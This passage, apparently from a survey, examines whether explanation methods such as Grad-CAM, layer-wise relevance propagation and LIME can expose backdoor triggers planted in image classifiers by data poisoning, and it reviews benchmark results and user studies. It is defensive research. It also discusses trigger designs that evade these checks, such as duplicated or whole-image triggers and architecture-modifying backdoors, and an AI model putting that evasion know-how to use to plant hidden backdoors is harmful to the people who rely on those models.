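A filter in a convolutional layer produces a *feature map*, a grid of its responses at each position in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to parts of objects and still keep track of where those parts are. For each feature map Aᵏ, they average the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions and use the average as a weight. They then add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU:

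αₖ = (1/Z) Σ over i, j of ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σ over k of αₖAᵏ)

The ReLU removes positions where the evidence counts against the class. Finally, they enlarge L to the size of the picture.

Gu and colleagues' road-sign networks had neurons in this layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Suppose one feature map responds to the sticker with a value of 5 in one cell and has a weight of 0.4 for "speed limit", while another has a value of 6 across the whole octagon and a weight of −0.3. The weighted sum is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 in the sticker's cell and −1.8 on the rest of the sign, so only the sticker remains after the ReLU. The result depends on the class the defender asks about, and for "stop" Grad-CAM would highlight the octagon instead. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal they asked about,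 while guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, gave nearly the same picture for both.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In VGG and AlexNet, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture. Networks for the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10 often end in a 4-by-4 grid, where each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels and a 3-by-3 patch fills about a seventh of one cell. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail, which they call Guided Grad-CAM.

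### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the network's output as a quantity to hand back, layer by layer, without gain or loss. They call it *relevance*. Each neuron k divides its relevance among the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

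R(i ← k) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ over h of aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k. Each neuron adds up the shares it receives and divides the total among its own inputs, until the relevance reaches the pixels. A neuron with relevance 0.9 whose two inputs supplied 3 and 1 would pass back 0.675 and 0.225. If the inputs nearly cancelled, supplying 3 and −2.9, the same rule would pass back 27 and −26.1.

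Practical versions change the rule to prevent such results. One adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance, and another gives positive contributions extra weight. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticises these variants because users have to tune or mix them for each dataset. Two relevance maps of the same picture can therefore differ even if both follow the method, because Bach and colleagues define it by constraints that many algorithms could satisfy.

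*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that in networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, the basic rule of relevance propagation gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. It therefore has the same trouble with plateaus as the gradient. Relevance propagation also requires access to the network's internals. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies it to the record of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps for computing gradients.

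### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for pictures:

1. Cut the picture into d *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw 1,000 random masks. A mask z has one entry per superpixel, set by a coin flip to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden).
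3. For each mask, fill the hidden superpixels with their own average colour, run the network on the result and record the class probability f(z).
4. Give each mask a proximity weight π(z), which is larger the more of the picture is visible.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d to the recorded probabilities.

The fit chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ over masks of π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + λ‖β‖²

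The last term discourages large coefficients and has little effect with 1,000 masks. The proximity weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the cosine distance between z and the mask that hides nothing, and ν is 0.25 by default. The full image gets a weight of 1, and an image with half its superpixels hidden gets about 0.5. Users usually see only the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, often the top five.

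The choice of filling affects whether LIME can reveal a trigger. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a superpixel can get a coefficient near zero, however important it is, if the filling resembles what it replaces. This is likely to happen with the yellow square from the road-sign experiments. If the square forms its own superpixel, its average colour is the same yellow, so filling it with that colour leaves the trigger in place. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out hidden superpixels, which avoids the problem unless the trigger is grey.

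Results also depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which presents a tool that lets users draw superpixels by hand, reports that LIME favours sharp edges and that noise can greatly change how the image is divided. A vivid patch therefore has a good chance of getting its own superpixel, whereas a faint one may share a superpixel with part of the object beneath it.

### Cost, resolution and access

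| Method | Access needed | Work per picture | Finest unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | Weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | One pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Last feature maps and their gradients | One forward and a partial backward pass | One cell of the feature map, e.g. 16 by 16 pixels |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights and every layer's activations | One forward pass and one backward sweep | One pixel |
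| LIME | Outputs only | 1,000 forward passes by default | One superpixel |

LIME is the only one of the four that a customer can use on a network behind another firm's interface. Ribeiro and colleagues allow f to be a plain yes or no, so LIME can work even if the firm returns a label without a probability. However, it is slow. In 2016 they needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. Hardware has improved since, but in Lin, Lee and Celik's *What Do You See?* (2020), methods that hide parts of the picture still took much longer than those that use a backward pass. The slowest, which hides groups of pixels, took more than 75 seconds per picture on a VGG-16 network. Explaining all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 with LIME would take 50 million runs of the network, compared with 50,000 forward and backward passes for gradient maps.

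A defender who has the weights can approximate LIME with less computation. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged the gradient over 20 steps between the picture and its filled-in version, multiplied it by the difference between the two, and summed the result over each superpixel. For a network with a single hidden layer, the top five superpixels were almost always the same as LIME's. For InceptionV3, a much deeper network, typically only two or three of the five matched, so the approximation is a poor substitute for LIME on the kind of network that people deploy.

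Fine resolution is useful only if the trigger is small. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 superpixels per picture on average, so each covers roughly 1,500 pixels at InceptionV3's input size of 299 by 299. LIME can at best highlight the whole superpixel that contains a one-pixel trigger.

### LIME on a picture with four superpixels

With only four superpixels there are 16 possible masks, so it is possible to use them all. Suppose the network gives the attacker's target class a probability of 0.95 when the trigger works and 0.05 when it does not, and give all masks equal weight. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that each coefficient is then a difference between two averages:

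βⱼ = (average of f over masks that show superpixel j) − (average of f over masks that hide it)

**(a) The trigger lies in superpixel 1.** The eight masks that show superpixel 1 all give 0.95, and the eight that hide it all give 0.05, so β₁ is 0.90. Half of the masks that show superpixel 3 also show the trigger, and so do half of the masks that hide superpixel 3. Both groups average 0.50, so β₃ is 0. β₂ and β₄ are 0 for the same reason.

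**(b) The trigger spans superpixels 1 and 2 and works only when both are visible.** Of the eight masks that show superpixel 1, four also show superpixel 2, so the average over those eight is 0.50. The eight masks that hide superpixel 1 all give 0.05. The difference is 0.45, and it is the same for superpixel 2 by symmetry.

**(c) Superpixels 1 and 2 each hold a complete trigger, so either one is enough.** The eight masks that show superpixel 1 all give 0.95. Four of the eight masks that hide it still show superpixel 2, so those eight average 0.50. The difference is again 0.45.

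| | Coefficient of superpixel 1 | Coefficient of superpixel 2 | Target probability with only 1 hidden | Target probability with both hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) One superpixel holds the trigger | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (b) Both are needed | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (c) Either is enough | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

LIME would highlight the same two superpixels equally in (b) and (c), but covering one of them stops the attack only in (b). The linear model accounts for two thirds of the variation in both cases, so the quality of the fit doesn't help to tell them apart. However, the intercept β₀ is −0.175 in (b) and 0.275 in (c), so the fitted probability for the full picture is 0.725 in (b) and an impossible 1.175 in (c). People who look only at the highlighted superpixels don't see the intercept. Covering every highlighted region and running the network again is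 safer.

Equal weighting is a reasonable simplification for real pictures. With four superpixels, the default proximity weights would give different coefficients in the two cases, about 0.62 in (b) and 0.28 in (c), but with 60 superpixels the coefficients would be nearly equal, at about 0.46 and 0.44. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) likewise found almost no difference between LIME's default weighting and equal weighting for inputs with 10 to 25 parts.

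Case (c) is harder for methods that hide one part of the picture at a time. The best-known is the occlusion test from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covers portions of the picture and records how the output changes. In (b), hiding either superpixel lowers the probability by 0.90, so both stand out. In (c), hiding superpixel 1 leaves the probability at 0.95 because the trigger in superpixel 2 still works, and vice versa, so every part of the picture scores zero. Covert and colleagues warn more generally that removing features one by one can give near-zero scores to a group that matters a lot. An attacker could exploit this by stamping two copies of the trigger far apart, if the network responds to each copy alone.

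### Which poisons could leave a trace

The table of attacks in the previous section separates visible triggers from faint ones, but for explanations it matters more whether the trigger is confined to a small area. Alberti and colleagues' single blue pixel is hard for a person to see, but it occupies one place, and covering that place removes it. In principle, an explanation could highlight it just as it could a Post-it note. The defender must compute the explanation on a picture that contains the trigger, for the class that the network predicted. Even then, an unlucky fill colour, a second copy of the trigger or a plateau in the gradient may keep a small trigger hidden. Lin and colleagues found that most of the methods they tried only partly highlighted planted triggers.

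A trigger that covers the **whole picture** leaves no compact region to highlight. If the trigger spans p superpixels and the network needs all of them, Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis implies that each gets a coefficient of about 0.90/2^(p−1), which is 0.45 for two superpixels but less than 0.002 for ten. The coefficients are just as small if any one of the p superpixels is enough, so making the trigger more robust does not make it easier to find. If each of 60 superpixels instead adds an equal amount to the probability, each gets 0.015. In all three cases, a whole-picture trigger produces a nearly flat map, and with only 1,000 random masks the small coefficients could disappear in sampling noise.

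Ribeiro and colleagues noted this limit, writing that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". BppAttack's reduced colour levels and WaNet's slight warping are cues of the same kind. Pixel-level maps do not depend on superpixels, but at best they would show a faint pattern across the whole image. A defender could treat an unusually flat map as suspicious, but a network that recognises a clean picture by its overall texture or lighting might also produce one.

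**Targeted clean-label attacks** use no trigger at test time. If a defender asked why Shafahi and colleagues' network classified the unaltered fish as a dog, the map could only assign credit to the fish and its surroundings. These methods credit pixels in the picture being explained, not the training pictures that caused the error. Explaining the poison itself is unlikely to help much either, because a map that highlights the dog in a picture labelled "dog" would look normal.

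An attack on **overall accuracy** produces errors with no single cause that a map could highlight. A map of a misclassified stop sign would probably highlight the sign, and an unpoisoned but inaccurate network could produce the same map. Yang and colleagues' hidden-class attack is similar, since a map of a truck classified as a bird may well highlight the truck.

A backdoor with a local trigger can leave a trace in both the poisoned training pictures and the triggered pictures that arrive after deployment, because both contain the trigger pattern. A defender who still has the training set can therefore look for the trigger before anyone uses it. If the defender has only clean pictures, there is no trigger for the map to highlight.

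### From what the network used to what it should have used

If a map highlights a small yellow square on a stop sign, it shows that the square influenced the answer, but someone must still decide whether it should have. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well people make this judgement. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf and no husky had snow behind it, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

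This is encouraging, but the students saw the pictures twice, and there was no control group that saw them twice without explanations, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to LIME. The students also knew that snow is not part of a wolf, whereas a person checking a face-recognition network may think it natural for the map to highlight sunglasses, even if the sunglasses are the trigger. A map that highlights snow also would not show whether an attacker had chosen snowy photographs of wolves or the photographs were snowy because wolves live in cold places.

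Automating the judgement is difficult for the same reason. *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024) proposes using LIME to find "spurious" features and retraining the network to rely on them less. It defines these partly as features that have high importance but are irrelevant to the task, such as background artefacts. However, its rule flags any feature that has a large LIME coefficient, that the output is sensitive to, or whose importance varies a lot between altered copies of the picture. None of these criteria measures relevance to the task. The octagonal outline of a stop sign could easily have a large coefficient, and if the rule flagged it, retraining would teach the network to rely less on the sign's shape.

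## Tests of whether explanations point at a planted trigger

When a researcher plants a backdoor, they know which pixels an explanation of the resulting error should highlight, because the trigger caused it. For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows this in advance. Lin and colleagues used planted triggers to test seven explanation methods. In their opening example, a network classifies a photograph of a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish, when a yellow square is in the corner of the picture. A correct explanation of "tench" would highlight the yellow square, but the saliency map in the example highlighted some hay instead.

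A test of this kind has four steps:

1. The researcher poisons a training set with a chosen pattern and trains a network on it.
2. Trials on clean and stamped pictures confirm that the backdoor works.
3. The researcher runs the explanation method on stamped test pictures, for the target class.
4. A program compares the highlighted region with the known position of the trigger.

This design doesn't require a person to judge whether a map looks sensible. It also avoids a flaw in some older tests, which blank out the highlighted pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. The blanked-out images are unlike anything the network trained on, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

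The trigger's outline still only approximates the region an explanation should highlight. In one of Lin and colleagues' AlexNet networks, replacing nearly all of a small trigger did not undo the misclassification, because the few remaining pixels were enough to set off the backdoor. If one corner of a square trigger is enough, a map that highlights only that corner is accurate but gets a low score. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) try to make the approximation closer. During training, they search for other patterns that might also set off the backdoor, aiming to leave only the intended one.

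### Seven methods on 36 backdoored networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 18 of the networks, a single grey square led to a single target class. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, covering 0.8, 3.2 or 7.2 per cent of the picture at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels. It sat either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 networks each had eight small triggers, which differed in texture, colour or shape and led to eight different classes.

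Four of the methods send gradients backwards through the network: the plain gradient map, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The other three, LIME, occlusion and feature ablation, cover parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a window across the picture, while feature ablation covers fixed blocks of a grid. The researchers drew 100 pictures from the ImageNet validation set and generated explanations for the stamped versions that the networks misclassified.

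To score a map, they ran an edge detector on it and drew the smallest rectangle B′ that contained all the edges. They compared B′ with the true trigger area B in two ways. The first is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area(B ∩ B′) / area(B ∪ B′)

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the rectangles do not touch. The second is the *recovering rate*. The researchers replaced everything inside B′ with the pixels of the original, unstamped picture, and counted how often the network then gave the correct class. Averaging their results over the 18 networks in each group gives these figures:

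| Method | IoU, one trigger | Recovering rate, one trigger | IoU, eight triggers | Recovering rate, eight triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
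| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

LIME had or tied for the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 networks with one trigger and on 14 of the 18 with eight triggers. Five of those 14 were ties with occlusion. For a 20-pixel square trigger in the corner on VGG-16, LIME had an IoU of 0.56 and a recovering rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 and 0.63 for Grad-CAM.

LIME did worse as the trigger grew. On VGG-16, its recovering rate in the corner fell from 0.98 to 0.75 for the 40-pixel square and 0.60 for the 60-pixel square. Averaged over all three architectures and both positions, the rates were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.67. This is probably because a small square fits inside one superpixel, while a large one spreads over several and LIME has to find them all. An attacker who uses a large trigger may therefore be harder to stop with LIME, although a person would spot a large trigger sooner.

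The architecture mattered as much as the method, so a method that worked on one network may be the wrong choice for another. Grad-CAM had an average recovering rate of 0.88 on the ResNet-50 networks with one trigger, but only 0.39 on VGG-16 and 0.52 on AlexNet. Its rectangle usually covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50, but marked only a small region inside it on the other two. On VGG-16, the plain gradient map outlined the edges of large triggers and missed the middle. The trigger's position also mattered, at least for the methods that cover blocks of a fixed grid. With a 60-pixel square on VGG-16, occlusion had a recovering rate of 0.45 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.09 when it was at a random position.

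Some of the individual rates probably rest on very few pictures. All seven recovery rates are multiples of one quarter for the VGG-16 network with randomly placed shapes, and multiples of one seventh for the corresponding ResNet-50. This would happen if only four and seven stamped pictures, respectively, had fooled those networks. The averages are therefore safer to rely on than any single rate.

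### High recovery with modest overlap

LIME was the best method at undoing the attack but one of the weaker ones at matching the trigger's outline, because the two scores penalize different mistakes. Suppose the trigger is 20 by 20 pixels and the rectangle is 30 by 30 and contains it. The IoU is only 400/900, or 0.44, yet restoring the original pixels inside the rectangle removes the trigger completely. A rectangle that covers exactly half the trigger and nothing else has a higher IoU, 0.50, but leaves the other half in place.

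Only IoU penalises a rectangle that is too large. If a map highlighted the entire picture, its IoU would be 0.008, but its recovering rate would be as high as the network's accuracy on clean pictures, because the procedure would put the whole original photograph back. Lin and colleagues also measured how many pixels still differed from the original after the repair, and a rectangle around the whole picture would score perfectly on that measure too.

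The paper's main claim, according to its abstract, is that six of the seven methods fail to highlight the trigger completely and one can uncover the entire trigger region. LIME did match the trigger exactly in some pictures, but its average IoU was 0.43, so it can have done so in at most 43 per cent of them. Three of the other methods had a higher average on the same networks. The results support a weaker claim, that LIME's rectangle usually contained enough of the trigger to undo its effect, along with a fair amount of the surrounding picture.

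A defender also doesn't have the original pixels and has to fill the rectangle with grey or invented content. On a stamped stop sign, a rectangle that is too large may then erase part of the sign. The recovering rate is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well a repair would work. Lin and colleagues say that cleaning inputs with these methods is difficult because part of the trigger often survives. Their scoring also assumes one trigger per picture, because a single rectangle has to enclose everything the map highlights.

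### Changing the score changes the winner

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used an edge detector as a baseline for 16 explanation methods. An edge detector doesn't use the network, but it still highlights the area around a pasted patch because the patch has sharp edges. They planted several backdoors in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, including four patches showing a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch was 64 by 64 pixels and was added to one in every 3,000 training pictures, at a random position, with altered colours, added noise and blurred edges. On the ResNet-50, these triggers worked on 92 to 98 per cent of validation pictures.

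For 100 stamped pictures, Casper and colleagues calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient map, LIME, feature ablation and two related methods did only slightly better than the edge detector on average, and most of the other methods had trouble matching it. A defender learns little about the network from a map that finds a patch no better than an edge detector, because the edge detector uses only the picture.

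The two sets of experiments disagree about occlusion. It was the worst of the seven methods on both scores in Lin and colleagues' tests with a 60-pixel square at a random position on ResNet-50, with an IoU of 0.11 and a recovering rate of 0.15. Casper and colleagues found it the best of 16 under nearly the same conditions. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. A correlation gives credit to a blurred map that is brightest in roughly the right place, whereas one stray bright spot can stretch a rectangle across half the picture. The size and step of the sliding window may also contribute, since Lin and colleagues kept the defaults and expected other settings to give better results.

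Disagreements like this one led Yang, Akhtar and colleagues to set out criteria for a fair benchmark in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024). They warn that how researchers process a map after computing it and which network output they explain can both distort a comparison. Their own benchmark also relies on planted backdoors.

LIME clearly outperformed gradient maps and guided backpropagation in an experiment that used evasion instead of poisoning. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, took crops of 112 of their own photographs and divided each into regions by colour. They then altered the pixels of one region at a time until Inception v3, an unpoisoned network, classified the picture as a wolf spider, which gave them 608 attacked pictures. For each picture, they took sets of LIME's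 top superpixels, ranging in size from one to 20, and compared the pixels in each set with an equal number of the brightest pixels from a gradient map and from guided backpropagation.

They ranked the three methods from 1 to 3 by overlap with the attacked region. LIME had a mean rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the gradient map 2.58, and all three did better than random pixels. Ranks give only the order of the methods, not how good the overlap was. The design also suited LIME, because the attacked regions were connected patches of similar colour, much like superpixels, though drawn by a different algorithm. Gradient maps tend to scatter their brightest pixels, which reduces their overlap with a solid region even when most of those pixels lie inside it.

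An evasion attack can also look just like a backdoor trigger. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes *LaVAN* as an attack that replaces a small part of the picture with noise, usually away from the main object. In the *LaVAN* paper (2018), a noisy square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2 per cent of the picture, produced the attacker's class in 91 per cent of the configurations tried, and with the desired confidence in 79 per cent. The noise went outside the range of valid pixel values, so no camera could have recorded it. Nobody had poisoned the network, so even a map that correctly highlights a strange patch on a misclassified picture does not show that the training data were poisoned. To find that out, the defender would have to look at the training set or the weights.

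### Maps that moved a little, or not at all

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, which may be the wrong layer for finding a tiny trigger. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a DenseNet-121 that detects 14 diseases in chest X-rays. Their dataset had 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They added a trigger, a black square between 1 and 4 pixels wide, to 40 per cent of the training images. With a 3-pixel square, the network predicted the attacker's chosen disease in nearly every triggered image, and it performed about as well on clean images as a clean network.

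Nwadike and colleagues then compared Grad-CAM maps of the same X-ray with and without the trigger, which sat in the centre of the image, over the breastbone. Without the trigger, the last layer's map was brightest in the middle of the lungs. With it, the brightest area shifted towards the breastbone. The map from an earlier layer located the trigger more precisely, especially after only a few rounds of training. They suggest that earlier layers are better at representing simple patterns, such as a few black pixels. A finer grid cannot be the reason, because the two layers had feature maps of the same size.

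Nwadike and colleagues showed these maps for only one X-ray. The trigger was also close to the area the last-layer map already highlighted, so a radiologist who saw only the triggered version might have noticed nothing strange. They did not examine triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see the disease. Still, running Grad-CAM at several layers takes little computation, and a defender who checks only the last layer could miss a small trigger.

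Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, used a trigger that changes each pixel value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. After scaling and rounding, nearly all the values are even, which an extra component in the network detects. On CIFAR-10, house-number photographs and traffic signs, Grad-CAM maps from all four stages of a ResNet-18 looked much the same with and without the trigger.

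Ma and colleagues attribute this to the faintness of the trigger, but their design suggests another reason. The extra component connects the input directly to the last pooling layer, bypassing all the convolutional layers. Grad-CAM uses only those layers, so it could not have shown the signal however strong it was. The backdoor also did not come from poisoned data. When Ma and colleagues tried to plant the same trigger by poisoning 10 or 20 per cent of the training pictures, an ordinary ResNet-18 failed to learn it. Their maps are a reason for caution when downloading a network with an unfamiliar architecture, but they provide little evidence about faint triggers that a network has learned from its data.

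### What people make of a correct map

In the tests described so far, a program scored the explanations using the trigger's known location. A person who uses an explanation has to notice the highlighted region, find it suspicious and act on it. Most of the students in the husky and wolf experiment did this with LIME's explanations, but the choice of pictures helped them. The ten predictions included a husky on snow labeled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled as a husky, so the errors themselves suggested that the classifier relied on snow.

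Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was right 97 per cent of the time on pictures of sky and bamboo alone, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They then tested 15 explanation methods, including LIME, on 190 pictures and compared each map with an ideal one that assigned all importance to the background. They scored the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

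Against a strict version of the ideal map, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a relaxed version, all of them scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The relaxed version is lenient because it weights the background by the method's own map of an empty background, so each method is scored partly against its own output. Even so, most of the methods highlighted the background, a planted cue that fills much of the picture.

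The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of gradient-based map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, depending on the kind of map, and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on the background. Most testers of the second network said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended it.

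The testers rejected a network trained on wrong labels much more firmly, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They did so because the predicted breeds were wrong, and hardly used the maps. This counts against trying to catch a backdoor this way, since a backdoored network classifies ordinary pictures correctly. Adebayo and colleagues add that most people can recognise a dog, and that testers might rely on the maps more in an unfamiliar field.

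The maps did not help find wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels in the bird and dog data, then computed maps for the same training pictures from two networks, one trained with the picture's correct label and one with the wrong label. The structural similarity between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so an auditor would see the same dog highlighted whether or not its label was correct.

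### Knowing the trigger and searching for it blind

A defender who suspects a particular trigger, such as a yellow square, can add it to a clean picture and check how the network responds, but a defender with no particular suspicion has to recognise the trigger when a map highlights it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared these situations on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The networks trained on hand X-rays estimated a child's stage of development. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class.

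This works the same way as the clean-label backdoor with a single blue pixel, though they did not call it poisoning. They accepted a network as "spurious" only if adding the signal made it assign more than 85 per cent of pictures from other classes to that class. This percentage is equivalent to an attack success rate. For a "normal" network, it had to stay below 10 per cent.

If the defender already knows about the tag and tests a picture that contains it, the maps are fairly good. But they are also fairly good at highlighting the tag when the network ignores it. The table gives the structural similarity between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

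| Task | Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand X-rays | Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient map | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient map | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient map came closer to marking only the tag as important for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. A high overlap with the trigger is therefore weak evidence unless the same method gives a low overlap on a clean network. Lin and colleagues and Casper and colleagues ran their overlap tests only on backdoored networks, so some of the overlap they measured may come from the look of the patch. The edge detector's strong results are consistent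 with this. Recovery is less open to this objection because the network's answer changes back only if the network was using what the rectangle removed.

None of the maps worked reliably for the blurred background, even for someone who knew what to look for. When the pictures contained no signal, the maps gave no sign that anything was wrong with the network. The gradient maps of the spurious and normal networks did differ somewhat, with a structural similarity of 0.37 on hand X-rays, but a defender with only one network can't make that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals, and offers a score that can compare all types of explanation in this setting. Even if some explanations do contain the information, a person still has to extract it.

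Adebayo and colleagues put that to the test in the 2022 work with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told some participants which spurious signals might be present and told the others nothing. Each participant rated from 1 to 5 whether to deploy a dog-breed classifier, with the help of one of three explanations or none. SmoothGrad is a gradient map averaged over noisy copies of the picture. TCAV measures how strongly a concept that the user has defined, such as "hospital tag", influences a class. Influence functions list the training pictures that affected a prediction most. These were the median ratings:

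| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Nobody clearly rejected the spurious network without being warned what to look for, but the median rating was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, which suggests that the explanations raised some doubt. With TCAV and with no explanation, the warning also lowered the median rating of the sound network from 4 to 3. With SmoothGrad, the spurious network got a median of 3 with or without the warning, so the warning did not lead participants to reject it. Only TCAV led warned participants to reject the spurious network. TCAV can help confirm a suspected trigger, such as sunglasses or yellow squares, but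 it can't find one that nobody has thought to name.

A defender who has kept the training set and caught one triggered picture can try to trace the error back to the training pictures that caused it, without having to recognise the trigger in a map. In the 2022 experiments, influence functions listed more pictures with the signal when the network relied on it, but only if the user picked a test picture that contained it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports a much stronger result with newer methods. Each class of CIFAR-10 had its own 3-by-3 trigger, which made the network predict the next class in the list, and 1 per cent of the training set was poisoned, or 50 pictures per class. Given a triggered test picture, the best method retrieved nearly all of the poisoned training pictures responsible. This backdoor is an easy case because the 50 pictures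 share an identical patch.

Casper and colleagues tested whether *feature synthesis* could help a defender who has no triggered picture to explain. Feature synthesis builds a pattern from scratch by adjusting it until the network gives a chosen class or a chosen neuron responds. They ran nine such methods on a ResNet-50 with 12 backdoors. The triggers were the four patches, four everyday objects, such as a fork, and four *styles*, which gave the whole picture the look of jellybeans, wood grain, elephant skin or a jaguar's coat. They then surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 assigned to each method and another 100 shown the output of all nine. For each backdoor, people looked at the synthesised patterns and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

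Even the best single method led people to the right answer less than half the time on average. People did best when they saw all nine sets of patterns together, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A real defender would have no list of eight options and would have to work out which of the 1,000 classes the attacker had chosen. However, these methods had no access to a triggered picture. The 16 explanation methods had one every time and mostly did little better than an edge detector.

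None of the nine methods helped people find the four style triggers. Casper and colleagues planted each trigger by altering one in 3,000 training pictures, and three of them then worked on at least 96 per cent of validation pictures.

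## Experiments that use explanations to screen images at test time

Screening images at test time does not change the network's weights, so the backdoor remains, and any image with the trigger that the screen misses can still activate it. The best-known screening systems use Grad-CAM to find a suspicious region and then test it automatically, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the region should have influenced the network.

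### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, set out to detect any object that occupies a small area and changes the network's answer on almost every picture. Backdoor patches fit this description, and so do evasion patches that fool an unpoisoned network. Ordinary objects can also dominate a Grad-CAM map, but a small one rarely changes the answer when someone pastes it into other pictures. SentiNet uses this difference:

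1. Classify the incoming picture and note the predicted class, y.
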